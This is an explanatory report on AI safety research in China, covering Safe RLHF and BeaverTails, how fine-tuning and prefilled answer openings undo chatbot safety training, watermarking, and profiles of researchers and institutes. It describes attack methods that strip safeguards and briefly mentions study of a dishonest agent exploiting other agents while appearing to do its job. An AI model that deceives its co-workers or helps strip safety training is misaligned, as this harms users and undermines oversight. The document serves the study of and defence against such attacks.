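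More than 70 annotators labelled the results. They first checked each answer, together with its question, for 14 kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk of any of these harms. Judging the pair together matters because a good answer can make a bad question harmless. For example, a reply that explains the penalties for theft is safe even though the question was not.

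The annotators then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators for earlier datasets usually gave one overall preference, so they had to decide how to weigh the two.

The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, because about three people labelled each pair. The labellers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the rankings contain a lot of noise.

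The labels also depend on the annotators, who had similar cultural backgrounds, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. People from different countries would probably disagree about what counts as harm in one of the 14 categories, "Controversial Topics, Politics".

### How Safe RLHF works

In the usual version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from that model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the single score in two.

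The *reward model* learns from the helpfulness rankings. It scores each answer, and its prediction of which of two answers people will find more helpful depends only on the difference between their scores. If the first scores 2 and the second scores 1, it predicts that people will find the first more helpful with probability 1 / (1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%.

The *cost model* learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but it also uses the safe and unsafe labels. These labels give its scores a fixed zero point, so an answer that scores above zero is probably harmful and one that scores below zero is probably safe. Without the zero point, the scores could be used to tell which of two answers was worse but not whether either was acceptable.

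The chatbot then trains to maximise its average reward while its average cost stays under a limit. The Lagrangian method, a standard way to handle such limits, turns this into one problem:

*min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0:  −R̄(θ) + λ × (C̄(θ) + d)*

Here *θ* stands for the chatbot's parameters, *R̄* for its average reward and *C̄* for its average cost. The limit on average cost is *−d*, and *λ* is the weight given to harm. Training changes *θ* to make the expression small, which means more reward and less cost. It also raises *λ* when average cost is over the limit and lowers *λ* when average cost is under it.

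Suppose the chatbot can give either of two answers to a question about medicines. The table shows each answer's score (reward minus *λ* times cost) for two values of *λ*.

| | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but risky answer | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Cautious answer | 2 | −1 | 2.2 | 3 |

Training favours the risky answer at the low value of *λ* and the cautious answer at the high value. The two answers score the same when *λ* is one third.

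The price changes gradually, according to the rule

*ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (C̄ + d)*

where *α* sets the speed. In the last round of their experiment, Dai and colleagues set the limit at −3, started *λ* at 1 and used an *α* of 0.04. If average cost were −2.5, it would be 0.5 over the limit. The logarithm of *λ* would rise by 0.04 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.02, and *λ* itself to about 1.02. If cost stayed there, the price would double in about 25 updates.

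The alternative is to fix the weight of the penalty for harmful answers in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones improved either helpfulness or safety and worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than Safe RLHF. A fixed weight has to suit the whole of training, but a chatbot that starts out giving many harmful answers needs a higher weight then than it does after it has improved.

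### Results and weak points

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. From the second round onward, researchers also attacked the latest version with questions and added the successful ones to the training set. According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Helpfulness improved too. Based on the human ratings, people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. GPT-4, an OpenAI model used as a second judge, also rated the final model higher on both measures.

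The fall in harmful answers is too large to be noise, but Alpaca was easy to improve because it had little safety training. The team also wrote many of the test questions itself and included a tenth of the questions from its own attacks in the test. Each conversation was a single question and answer, so the result does not cover users who lead a chatbot towards a harmful answer over several turns.

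The limit also doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter rule, that every answer must have a cost of zero or less, but replaced it with a limit on the average cost because the stricter rule is hard to train. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which would satisfy a limit of zero despite the one very harmful answer. The limit also applies to the cost model's estimate of harm, and in the second and third rounds that model misclassified about one in seven answers as safe or unsafe.

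Later papers try to supply guarantees that Safe RLHF lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but notes that the method gives no formal assurance of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge on the best solution, without a separate reward model and for conversations of any length. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to stay within the limits, because people have to read their output.

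### What came from reinforcement learning

The second half of Safe RLHF comes from safe reinforcement learning, which predates chatbots. For example, an engineer might want a robot arm to move as fast as possible while keeping the average force on nearby objects under a limit. Safe RLHF uses the same mathematics, with helpfulness in place of speed and harm in place of force. Dai and colleagues take their objective from a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning under risk limits, and describe their work as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

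The first half came from language-model research, where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were already using human comparisons, reward models and deliberate attacks to train chatbots. The group's contribution was to separate the two kinds of judgement and connect them to a constrained training method.

Yaodong Yang's page in the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing papers, lists a 2026 paper that applies game theory to the Western bias of language models, a problem in alignment. The paper treats agreement between cultures as a negotiation and looks for a Nash consensus. This builds on the idea of an outcome that no party can improve by changing its own position alone.

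### Why he turned to alignment

The evidence suggests that Yang did not bring an alignment agenda with him from London, though he did bring the methods. An imported agenda would require safety papers from before the move. His earlier profile does not mention alignment, and the BeaverTails data cannot be older than Alpaca, which Stanford University researchers released in March 2023. Safe reinforcement learning belongs to AI safety in the broad sense, so any papers he wrote on it in London would make the change in his research less abrupt, but they would not make him an alignment researcher before he left.

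ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a more convincing explanation. The group's paper on evaluating models' values followed about six months later, and *BeaverTails* in July 2023. *BeaverTails* begins with the recent arrival of large language models and cites news reports about people bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. These models also gave specialists in reinforcement learning an obvious opportunity, because RLHF had made their methods part of how companies trained chatbots. Yang might well have made the same change in London. But neither *BeaverTails* nor his profiles give his reasons, so this explanation rests on timing and on how the group introduced its work.

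Demand from Chinese institutions probably came later and helped the agenda grow. According to the Berggruen Institute, Yang took a leading role in aligning Baichuan 2, a Chinese company's model, as well as the Pengcheng Naohai model and Hong Kong's HKGAI models. He also became chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute separate from Zhu's. Baichuan 2 came out in September 2023, two months after BeaverTails. Peking University International S&T Innovation Center's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* describes a project in Shanghai that draws on BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, so that project must also have come after them. Yang could have received an informal request earlier, but there is no public evidence of one.

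His colleagues may also have influenced him. Zhu had published on value alignment in 2022, and he co-authored the group's paper on evaluating the values of language models. Whichever influence mattered most, the alignment agenda seems to have begun in Beijing.

### Why alignment can wear off

One of the group's main results since then casts doubt on how long the effects of methods such as Safe RLHF last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, presented at ACL 2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues examined why a little extra training can undo a model's safety training. They concluded that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned first. The "resistance" in the title is like a spring's and does not imply that a model wants to keep its old values.

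The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A word that a model gives a probability of ½ takes one bit to store, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a set of texts well can therefore compress them well. If further training makes a model worse at compressing its safety examples, the model has become less likely to produce the behavior shown in those examples.

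Ji and colleagues consider a large set of pretraining text, a much smaller set of alignment examples, and a third set, smaller still, that someone uses to train the finished model further. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the third set damages compression of both earlier sets, and that the damage is inversely proportional to their size. In their spring analogy,

*F ∝ size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it*

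where *F*, the pull, is the same for both sets. Suppose a company pretrains a model on 1 trillion words and aligns it with 100 million. The pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, so a small amount of new training would disturb the aligned behaviour roughly 10,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

To test this, the researchers further trained aligned models of several types and sizes and tracked their performance. Performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. More heavily aligned models returned to that behaviour faster. The effect was also stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data, which is worrying because developers keep increasing both.

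The experiments are better evidence than the exact ratio. The proof treats the model as compressing all three sets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the order may matter. It also assumes the sets are independent and follow a particular statistical distribution. Compression is also an indirect measure of harm, because a model could become worse at predicting the wording of its safety examples and still refuse dangerous requests, using different words.

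If a model's parameters are released openly, someone with a small dataset may be able to reverse much of the safety improvement, so a figure such as 2.45% harmful answers describes the model only as it was on the day of release. Dai and colleagues saw a related danger in their own data, which a malicious user could use to make a model more harmful.

### Who paid

The main texts of *BeaverTails* and *Safe RLHF* name no funder, so they do not show whether NSFC, the university or a company paid for the work. Neither mentions a talent award.

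Dai and colleagues report paying annotators an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average, and call the financial costs of such research substantial. If each of the 333,963 safety labels in BeaverTails took one minute, wages at those rates would total $39,000 to $51,000, about as much as one of Shanghai's Pujiang grants. The rankings and the annotation firm's charges would add to that, and the same work would probably have cost more in London.

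None of Yang's three profiles lists a Chinese national talent award, and it is unclear whether he holds one. They mention only one government talent scheme, the Exceptional Talent Scheme, for which the UK Home Office selected him while he was working in London.

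## Tianxing He and Kaifeng Lyu at Tsinghua University

Tianxing He and Kaifeng Lyu are assistant professors at Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) in Beijing. Both published on AI safety before they returned, unlike Yaodong Yang, who seems to have taken up alignment in Beijing.

Tianxing He earned his first two degrees at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was then a postdoc at the University of Washington and joined IIIS in September 2024, according to his website. Lyu graduated from Tsinghua in 2019, finished a doctorate at Princeton in 2024 and held a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Tsinghua University's profile *Kaifeng Lyu*. The profile doesn't include the date of his return, but he was teaching at Tsinghua by autumn 2025. Neither man's pages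 include a reason for his move. The China Initiative ended before either of them left the United States.

### From watermarks to simulated towns

Tianxing He published his first safety paper in 2019 with his doctoral supervisor. They tested whether someone could trick a dialogue model into using offensive language. In 2020 they tried to correct such behaviour by training models on examples of what not to say. Most of his other doctoral work was on language generation in general.

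By 2023 he was working on how to tell machine-written text from human writing. He and his co-authors trained detectors on the output of many language models and found that no detector worked on the output of all the other models. They also developed SemStamp, a watermark meant to survive paraphrasing. Earlier watermarks depended on the choice of individual words, so rewording a text could erase them. SemStamp divides possible sentences into regions by meaning, and the model keeps only sentences that fall in permitted regions. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it usually stays in the same region.

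If a quarter of the regions are permitted, about five sentences in an ordinary 20-sentence essay would fall in them by chance. If 18 do, the text almost certainly carries the watermark, since the odds of a coincidence are about 1 in 600 million (assuming the sentences are independent).

When he arrived at Tsinghua, he planned to work on "simulation / gaming / safety", according to an early version of his faculty page. He has since added eight projects to his website, two of them about attacks. One tests the safeguards of models that accept images as well as text. The other examines how a dishonest AI agent could take advantage of the agents it works with while the system still appears to do its job.

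Four of the eight projects involve simulation, games or role-play. In one, his group used census data to create 100 simulated people and study how public health measures affect attitudes to vaccines. Another simulates a city's economy, with households, firms, a central bank and a government. The remaining two test models on cryptography and competitive programming. The cryptography test is somewhat relevant to safety, because a model that can break codes could help an attacker.

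A ninth paper, on how to tell whether a particular image was in a model's training data, appeared at a conference in 2025, but his early faculty page already listed it as a preprint.

Tianxing He therefore brought a safety agenda back to China, though it has changed. He still looks for ways to make AI systems misbehave, as he did in 2019, but none of the eight new projects is about watermarking. Safety is also a smaller part of his research than his job description might suggest.

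### Why harmless training can make a chatbot less safe

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot, meaning they train it further for a particular job. This can weaken its safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for an easy way to prevent this.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, going through the data six times. They varied whether they included a safety prompt during fine-tuning and whether they included it during testing. The safety prompt is a standing instruction, placed before the user's question, that tells the chatbot to be helpful but safe.

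They then measured the percentage of test problems that the chatbot answered correctly (its maths score). To measure safety, they sent it 400 plainly harmful requests from four categories that tend to cause problems after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (very harmful), and only a 5 counted as a failure.

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in testing | Maths score (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
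|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 20.32 | 2.75 |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| No | No | 33.39 | 11.00 |
| Yes | No | 31.59 | 6.83 |
| Yes | Yes | 33.51 | 18.08 |
| No | Yes | 30.00 | 1.08 |

Developers usually use the same prompt during and after fine-tuning, because a model tends to do best on questions that look like its training data. Here, using the safety prompt both times gave the worst result, about 72 harmful replies out of 400. Adding it only after fine-tuning cut the number to about four. The chatbot scored 3.5 points lower in maths but kept nearly three quarters of the gain over its best score before fine-tuning.

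A plausible explanation is that the chatbot learns to comply with any request formatted like its maths training examples. If that format includes the safety prompt, the prompt stops working as a warning. A safety prompt not seen during fine-tuning still works. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully understand the mechanism.

The fine-tuned figures are averages of three runs, which varied far too little to explain a drop from 18% to 1%. The method also worked on other models, though less completely. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, it reduced harmful replies from 27% to 4.5%, compared with 0.75% before fine-tuning. On a set of medical conversations, fine-tuning had done less damage, so the improvement was smaller, from 3.75% to 1.5%.

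The failure rate depended heavily on the choice of test questions. The version fine-tuned and tested without the safety prompt failed on 11% of the 400 requests, but on only 0.26% of those in AdvBench, an older, widely used test. A company that ran only AdvBench would have concluded that its chatbot was still safe.

Lyu and colleagues also tried adding 2,483 harmful requests, paired with safe refusals, to the maths data. This almost eliminated harmful replies to similar requests, but helped less with 100 questions that began like a maths problem and ended with a harmful request. When the safety prompt was used both during and after fine-tuning, the extra examples cut failures on these questions from 38 to 12. When the prompt was added only after fine-tuning, the chatbot failed on five without the extra examples and four with them.

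The method depends on the company controlling the prompt, which is realistic for a chatbot on the company's own website. But anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the safety prompt, so the method doesn't stop deliberate misuse of such models.

### Safety in the first few words

Lyu was third of eight authors on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This may explain why the training is so easy to undo. A chatbot that has begun with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, so training can succeed in tests by teaching little more than the opening.

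They first showed how much an answer's opening words alone can reduce harmful output. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama 2 with no safety training, and it produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. With Gemma, a Google model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1%.

They then compared models before and after safety training, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of predictions:

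*D = Σ p(token) × ln [p(token) / q(token)]*

Here *p* is the probability the safety-trained model gives each possible next token, and *q* is the probability the original model gives it. Suppose only two openings are possible, a refusal and "Sure". If the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, and the original gives them 10% and 90%, then *D* is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln (1/9), or about 1.76. If the two models agree exactly, *D* is zero.

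Qi and colleagues calculated *D* at each position in a set of harmful answers. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer has begun, the trained model continues it much as the original would. The trained models almost never gave harmful answers at first, but did so more than half the time once enough of a harmful answer was already in place.

Fine-tuning also changes the opening tokens most. After six small updates on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues made safety training more durable by limiting how much fine-tuning could change those first tokens. They also trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several common attacks. Ji and colleagues at Peking University attribute the same fragility to the small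 size of safety datasets, and both explanations may be right.

Other researchers have since tried to make safety training reach further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made models suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, even if the model keeps writing it. A defence could use those signals to stop the answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues and tries to protect the safety-related tokens during fine-tuning.

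The problem is not solved. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), in which Huawei researchers compared 32 models, found that later training can still make models systematically less safe. It also warns about services that let users write the beginning of a model's answer.

### What Lyu's group has published since

Lyu did the work on fine-tuning and shallow safety training at Princeton. Since joining Tsinghua, he has mostly published on how models learn. Three of the papers on his website with current students cover a common training algorithm, how often a model can usefully see the same data, and the order in which it sees good and bad data. According to the third, much of the benefit of the best data is lost because developers often save it for the end of training, when each example changes the model least.

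Lyu's recent paper closest to alignment is about weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from a weaker one and outperforms it. Alignment researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Lyu and his co-authors proved that the effect can occur even in a very simple kind of neural network. He lists the paper under generalization rather than safety.

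Lyu still describes safety as one of his three main interests. He wants to know why models that behave well on average fail in extreme cases, and whether a systematic method, comparable to cryptography, could permanently solve a large class of safety problems. Understanding how training works might help with both, but only in the long term.

Lyu published on alignment before he returned to China, so his interest in it clearly predates the move. It is less certain that alignment will become his group's research agenda. At the start of 2026, his website listed no new paper on safety training from the group, but his first doctoral students had been there for only a few months.

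### How the institute hires

IIIS does not advertise for alignment researchers. Its notice for one assistant professorship in computer science, *计算机科学教研系列准聘教师* (2025), mentions theory, information security and network science, and welcomes candidates in AI and financial technology. Candidates need a doctorate and preferably postdoctoral experience, and Tianxing He and Lyu had both. The first contract is for a fixed term. Renewal, promotion and tenure follow "standard international practices", but the notice does not define these or give the timing of reviews.

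The notice also gives no salary or startup sum. The nearest published offer is from Tsinghua's College of AI, a separate unit under the same dean. Tsinghua University's *WE ARE HIRING* promises new professors "substantial start-up resources", computing support, and help with housing and schools. The only number in it is two university-funded doctoral places a year, or six over three years. Lyu's group at IIIS has grown at about that rate. Two doctoral students joined in 2025 and two more in 2026, when a fifth also moved over from elsewhere.

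Neither man's pages list a national award, and there is no other sign that one funded either appointment. Lyu returned too soon after his doctorate to qualify for the Overseas Fund under its usual rules, so he could have applied only under its exception for outstanding researchers.

Personal connections may matter more than the wording of an advertisement. Lyu had been an undergraduate at IIIS, in its selective Yao Class. Xinran Gu, one of the three joint first authors on his fine-tuning paper, was visiting Princeton from IIIS at the time. The institute therefore had years to judge Lyu's work before hiring him. It also recruits from outside, since Tianxing He had no comparable degree from Tsinghua.

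### Second posts in Shanghai and Xiong'an

Tianxing He also works part-time at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Xiongan AI Institute, which both appear to be part of his employer's network. Tsinghua says that IIIS works with local governments to start research institutes in Nanjing, Xi'an, Beijing and Shanghai. Qi Zhi is probably the Shanghai one. The Xiongan institute opened in June 2025 in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. IIIS founded it with the local authorities and another Tsinghua institute to attract leading AI projects and research teams, according to Taibo's *Xiong'an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute officially unveiled its plaque* (2025).

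Neither institute seems to publish what it pays part-time professors or how much computing time they receive. The job notices on Tianxing He's website are the best evidence of what the posts provide. Qi Zhi has offered full-time research jobs to graduates taking a year out before further study, and a job for a video game developer. The Xiongan institute has advertised for game engineers and artists.

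A university startup package may not cover these people, and one engineer's salary could use up the smallest Overseas Fund grant. If a second institute pays that salary, the professor can spend the university's money on students and computing. The graduates on a year out also let a new group start experiments before its own doctoral students arrive.

However, the advertised engineering jobs are all for games, so they help his simulations more than his safety research. His interest in games and simulation predates the Xiongan post. He had already planned to work on them when he arrived, nine months before the institute opened, and had built the first version of a program for displaying simulated towns himself. Students have since produced a better version. The second posts have probably let him do more of what he already wanted, and may have shifted the group's work toward games.

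### Students, courses and a monthly lunch

Tianxing He hosts a monthly AI safety lunch at Tsinghua during term. Two students present at each lunch, in Chinese. People who work on AI safety elsewhere in Beijing can ask to join by sending him a short introduction and a CV. The lunches cost very little and could reach students whose professors do not work on safety. No attendance figures or list of talks appear to be public, so it is unclear how many people they have drawn into the field.

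According to its Tsinghua profile, his research group also presents safety as one of its two main questions, asking what harm AI could do to society and how to prevent it. The other question is whether AI can simulate social change. A student who joins to build simulations will therefore at least hear about safety research.

Lyu will probably have most of his influence through his own students. He has five doctoral students and one master's student, and Tsinghua University's *Foundations of Machine Learning Lab (FunML Lab)* lists safety and alignment among the group's research directions. He has taught a course on building large language models from scratch and another on mathematics for computer science and AI. Neither course has safety in its title, but students need both subjects for experiments like his.

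Some of the people he trains will take the research agenda back abroad. Two undergraduates who worked with him graduated in 2024 and went on to doctorates at Princeton and Stanford.

### Andrew Yao's influence

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao founded IIIS and is its dean. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and left a professorship at Princeton to join Tsinghua. He has also led the College of AI since it opened in April 2024.

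Yao is unusually active on AI safety for someone with that much influence over hiring. In 2023 he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. At the fifth meeting, he and other participants called on governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They also warned that people could lose control of increasingly autonomous systems. In March 2026 the dialogues' organisers held a safety seminar at his college.

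No public document shows that Yao chose Tianxing He or Lyu because of their safety work. Lyu's record in machine learning theory would have made him a strong candidate without any safety papers, and the institute's advertisements state no preference for safety researchers. A young researcher might still reasonably expect Yao, as dean, to value safety work, even at a review where the committee mostly counts papers.

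Yao's college has also hired a safety researcher who built his career in China. Yinpeng Dong earned both his degrees at Tsinghua, stayed on as a postdoc, and became an assistant professor at the College of AI in February 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*. His research topics include the safety and alignment of large models, and he is also assistant to the dean. At IIIS, Xu Wei's research group works on AI security and privacy.

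Dong's appointment suggests that Yao's units are willing to hire good safety researchers wherever they trained, which makes the other two appointments weaker evidence about returnees in general. Tianxing He and Lyu show that a returnee can arrive with safety research already under way, but two people at one institute are too few to show how often that happens. Similar hires at universities where the dean has no particular interest in AI safety would be better evidence of a wider pattern.

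## Returnees and home-trained researchers in Chinese AI safety compared

Minlie Huang, who leads one of China's most active AI safety groups, and his Tsinghua colleague Yinpeng Dong both earned their doctorates in China, so safety research there does not depend entirely on returnees. There appears to be no published count of where the field's senior researchers trained, so it is unclear how much of the research returnees lead.

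### Who leads the main groups

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identifies 11 "key" research groups. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial Chinese authorship and dealt with the safety of large models or of AI for science. A group made the list if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on three or more of these papers.

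| Group | Examples of its safety research |
|---|---|
| PAIR Lab, Peking University | The social side of alignment; using weaker models to correct stronger ones |
| Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, Peking University | How a model internally represents beliefs |
| Natural language processing group, Fudan University | Making models forget harmful material; agents and social norms; watermarks; safe use of tools |
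| AI Security Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Risks of AI agents in science |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Tests for misuse and for Chinese values; attacks disguised as computer code |
| Microsoft Research Asia | Written safety guidelines for models; misuse in chemistry |
| ByteDance Responsible AI | Making models forget harmful material; watermarks |

The list also includes Huang's group, another language laboratory at Tsinghua and a generative AI laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong. The eleventh is probably Tianjin University's language laboratory, whose papers Concordia AI also discusses.

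Concordia AI does not record where the leaders earned their doctorates, and some groups would be hard to classify even with that information. ByteDance's safety papers count as Chinese, although the researchers who did the work were based in the United States. A large group may also have both returnees and home-trained researchers in senior positions, and one senior researcher is enough to put the group on the list.

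The selection rule favours established professors. A new assistant professor with two students will rarely guide three papers in a year, so the rule can easily miss recent returnees. Tianxing He and Kaifeng Lyu joined Tsinghua after the list came out. The rule also leaves out safety research on smaller models, which would exclude many robustness papers and Song-Chun Zhu's experiment with robots.

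The field has grown since. *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of 2024, counts 24 key groups by December, mostly in universities. Part of the increase may come from the longer period covered. If both counts start in April 2023, a professor who guides one paper every five months would have two by May 2024 and four by December, and would join the list without publishing more often. In July, Concordia AI's newsletter announced a 2026 edition of the main report, so the 2024 list is no longer the latest.

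New arrivals from abroad cannot explain much of the early growth in Chinese AI safety output, which rose from about six papers a month between April and October 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the next six months. Few professors could have moved to China, recruited students and published in that time. Most of the extra papers must have come from people who already had posts there and took up the subject after ChatGPT appeared. Some of these people, such as Yaodong Yang, were returnees.

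### Six professors

The table compares four returnees with two professors who have Chinese doctorates. It includes the returnees because they moved, so it is not a representative sample of the field.

| Researcher | Country of doctorate | Post in China | Safety papers before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song-Chun Zhu | United States | 2020 | Unclear; a value alignment paper followed in 2022 |
| Yaodong Yang | United Kingdom | By July 2023 | Apparently none on alignment |
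| Tianxing He | United States | 2024 | Yes, from 2019 |
| Kaifeng Lyu | United States | By autumn 2025 | Yes, in 2024 |
| Yinpeng Dong | China | 2025 | Does not apply |
| Minlie Huang | China | By October 2023 | Does not apply |

Two of the four returnees had clearly published on safety before they moved. Zhu's case is doubtful, and Yang's depends on whether safe reinforcement learning counts as safety research.

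Classifying researchers by where they earned their doctorates also misses some returnees. Many Young Thousand Talents winners, for example, had Chinese doctorates and went abroad only as postdocs. A survey that classified safety professors only by their degrees would count such people as home-trained and understate the importance of returnees.

### Two careers that began at home

Huang leads safety research at Tsinghua's Conversational AI group and its Foundation Model Research Center. Concordia AI listed the two separately in October 2023 but combined the entries the following year because he led the relevant work at both. He was therefore already prominent in the field when Yang's group released its best-known papers.

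He probably came to safety through chatbots, judging by the name of the older group. Anyone who builds a public chatbot soon has to deal with insulting or dangerous replies. Tianxing He's first safety paper, written in Massachusetts, dealt with the same problem. Researchers in different countries can thus arrive at similar questions because they build similar systems.

Huang's group compares well with Yang's on Concordia AI's measures of research quality. Both are among eight groups where a senior safety author has won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranks in the top 2% of their field by citations. These honours mostly reflect earlier work in other parts of AI, so they show that the groups' leaders are able but don't show that their safety papers are good.

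Dong spent his whole career before his appointment at Tsinghua, where a young researcher could learn to study robustness without going abroad. The university's Statistical AI and Learning Group worked with the company RealAI to test whether altered images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The group also developed an attack on systems in which several AI agents work together. The attack uses a virtual team of chatbots to simulate threats to agents at different levels and in different roles. Such attacks matter because when a company has several models work together, one compromised model may influence the rest.

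### Do returnees choose different topics?

The six careers only loosely fit a pattern in which returnees work on alignment and loss of control, which Western researchers took up early, and home-trained groups prefer robustness, content safety and evaluation. Among the returnees, Zhu and Yang work on alignment and Lyu studies why safety training wears off, but Tianxing He mostly looks for attacks and ways to detect machine-written text. Dong, who trained in China, lists alignment among his topics.

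Six people are too few to test whether researchers' topics are related to where they trained. Even if all four returnees worked on alignment and both home-trained professors worked on robustness, a split that clean would occur by chance once in 15 times if topic and training were unrelated. If 60% of returnees and 40% of home-trained leaders worked mainly on alignment, a study would need about 95 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, but China had only 24 key groups at the end of 2024.

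Counting papers instead of professors would give larger numbers but would not solve the problem, because a professor with ten papers on alignment has made one choice of subject, not ten independent ones. Many groups also cover several topics. Fudan's group works on both agents' social norms and watermarks. Tianjin's laboratory has studied whether a model's values carry over between languages, and its OpenEval test checks for signs that a model seeks power or would cooperate with other AI systems. OpenEval could be classed as evaluation because of its method or as loss of control because of its subject, so a count by topic would depend on how the work was labeled.

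Chinese regulation gives every research group a reason to study content safety, whether its leader is a returnee or trained in China. Developers of public chatbots must register them with the government, and they registered 238 in 2024. According to Concordia AI, registration involves testing the model against a bank of questions, including some about content that violates "core socialist values" or discriminates. Companies need methods and datasets for this work, and universities can supply them.

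Officials seem to have been less worried about losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A professor who depends on public money might notice such a ranking. But official priorities may be changing, since the same newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

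Popular products also influence what researchers study, so a research agenda can start without returnees bringing it from abroad. When the AI agent OpenClaw became a national concern, Tsinghua and the company Ant Group published a security framework for it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing University and a government-affiliated institute disclosed and patched a vulnerability.

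Safety remains a small part of the research even where returnees work with a sympathetic dean. Tsinghua IIIS's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026) covers the first half of the year at He and Lyu's institute. Its contents page lists three pages on AI safety, compared with 13 each on large models and robotics.

### Ideas that arrive as papers and datasets

A Chinese group can adopt a foreign safety agenda without hiring anyone who has worked on it. Shanghai AI Lab's evaluation platform, OpenCompass, includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give true answers, and Adversarial GLUE, which tests how well they withstand attacks. Both came from other groups, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Benchmarks are particularly easy to borrow because their questions and scoring rules specify much of the method.

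Chinese researchers have also added to methods that spread through publication. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese partner tried to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, by building a library of safety guidelines and combining them with the user's input. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark tests for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

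Superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than people, shows how long adoption can take. In January 2024, Tencent published a report with a chapter on aligning large models that noted OpenAI's spending on the subject. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, said he was pursuing superalignment too, but by May the company had published no papers on it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covers January to March of that year, includes Chinese papers on the subject. Chinese companies had known of the idea for at least a year before those papers, so lack of exposure to it was evidently not the main obstacle.

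### Visitors, co-authors and dialogues

Students and co-authors can pass on details that papers omit, such as which experiments failed. Xinran Gu, for example, worked on Lyu's fine-tuning study as a visitor from Tsinghua, so no Chinese university had to recruit Gu. Concordia AI also highlights three international collaborations from 2024 on the risks of AI in science, including one that tested language models' safety in chemistry.

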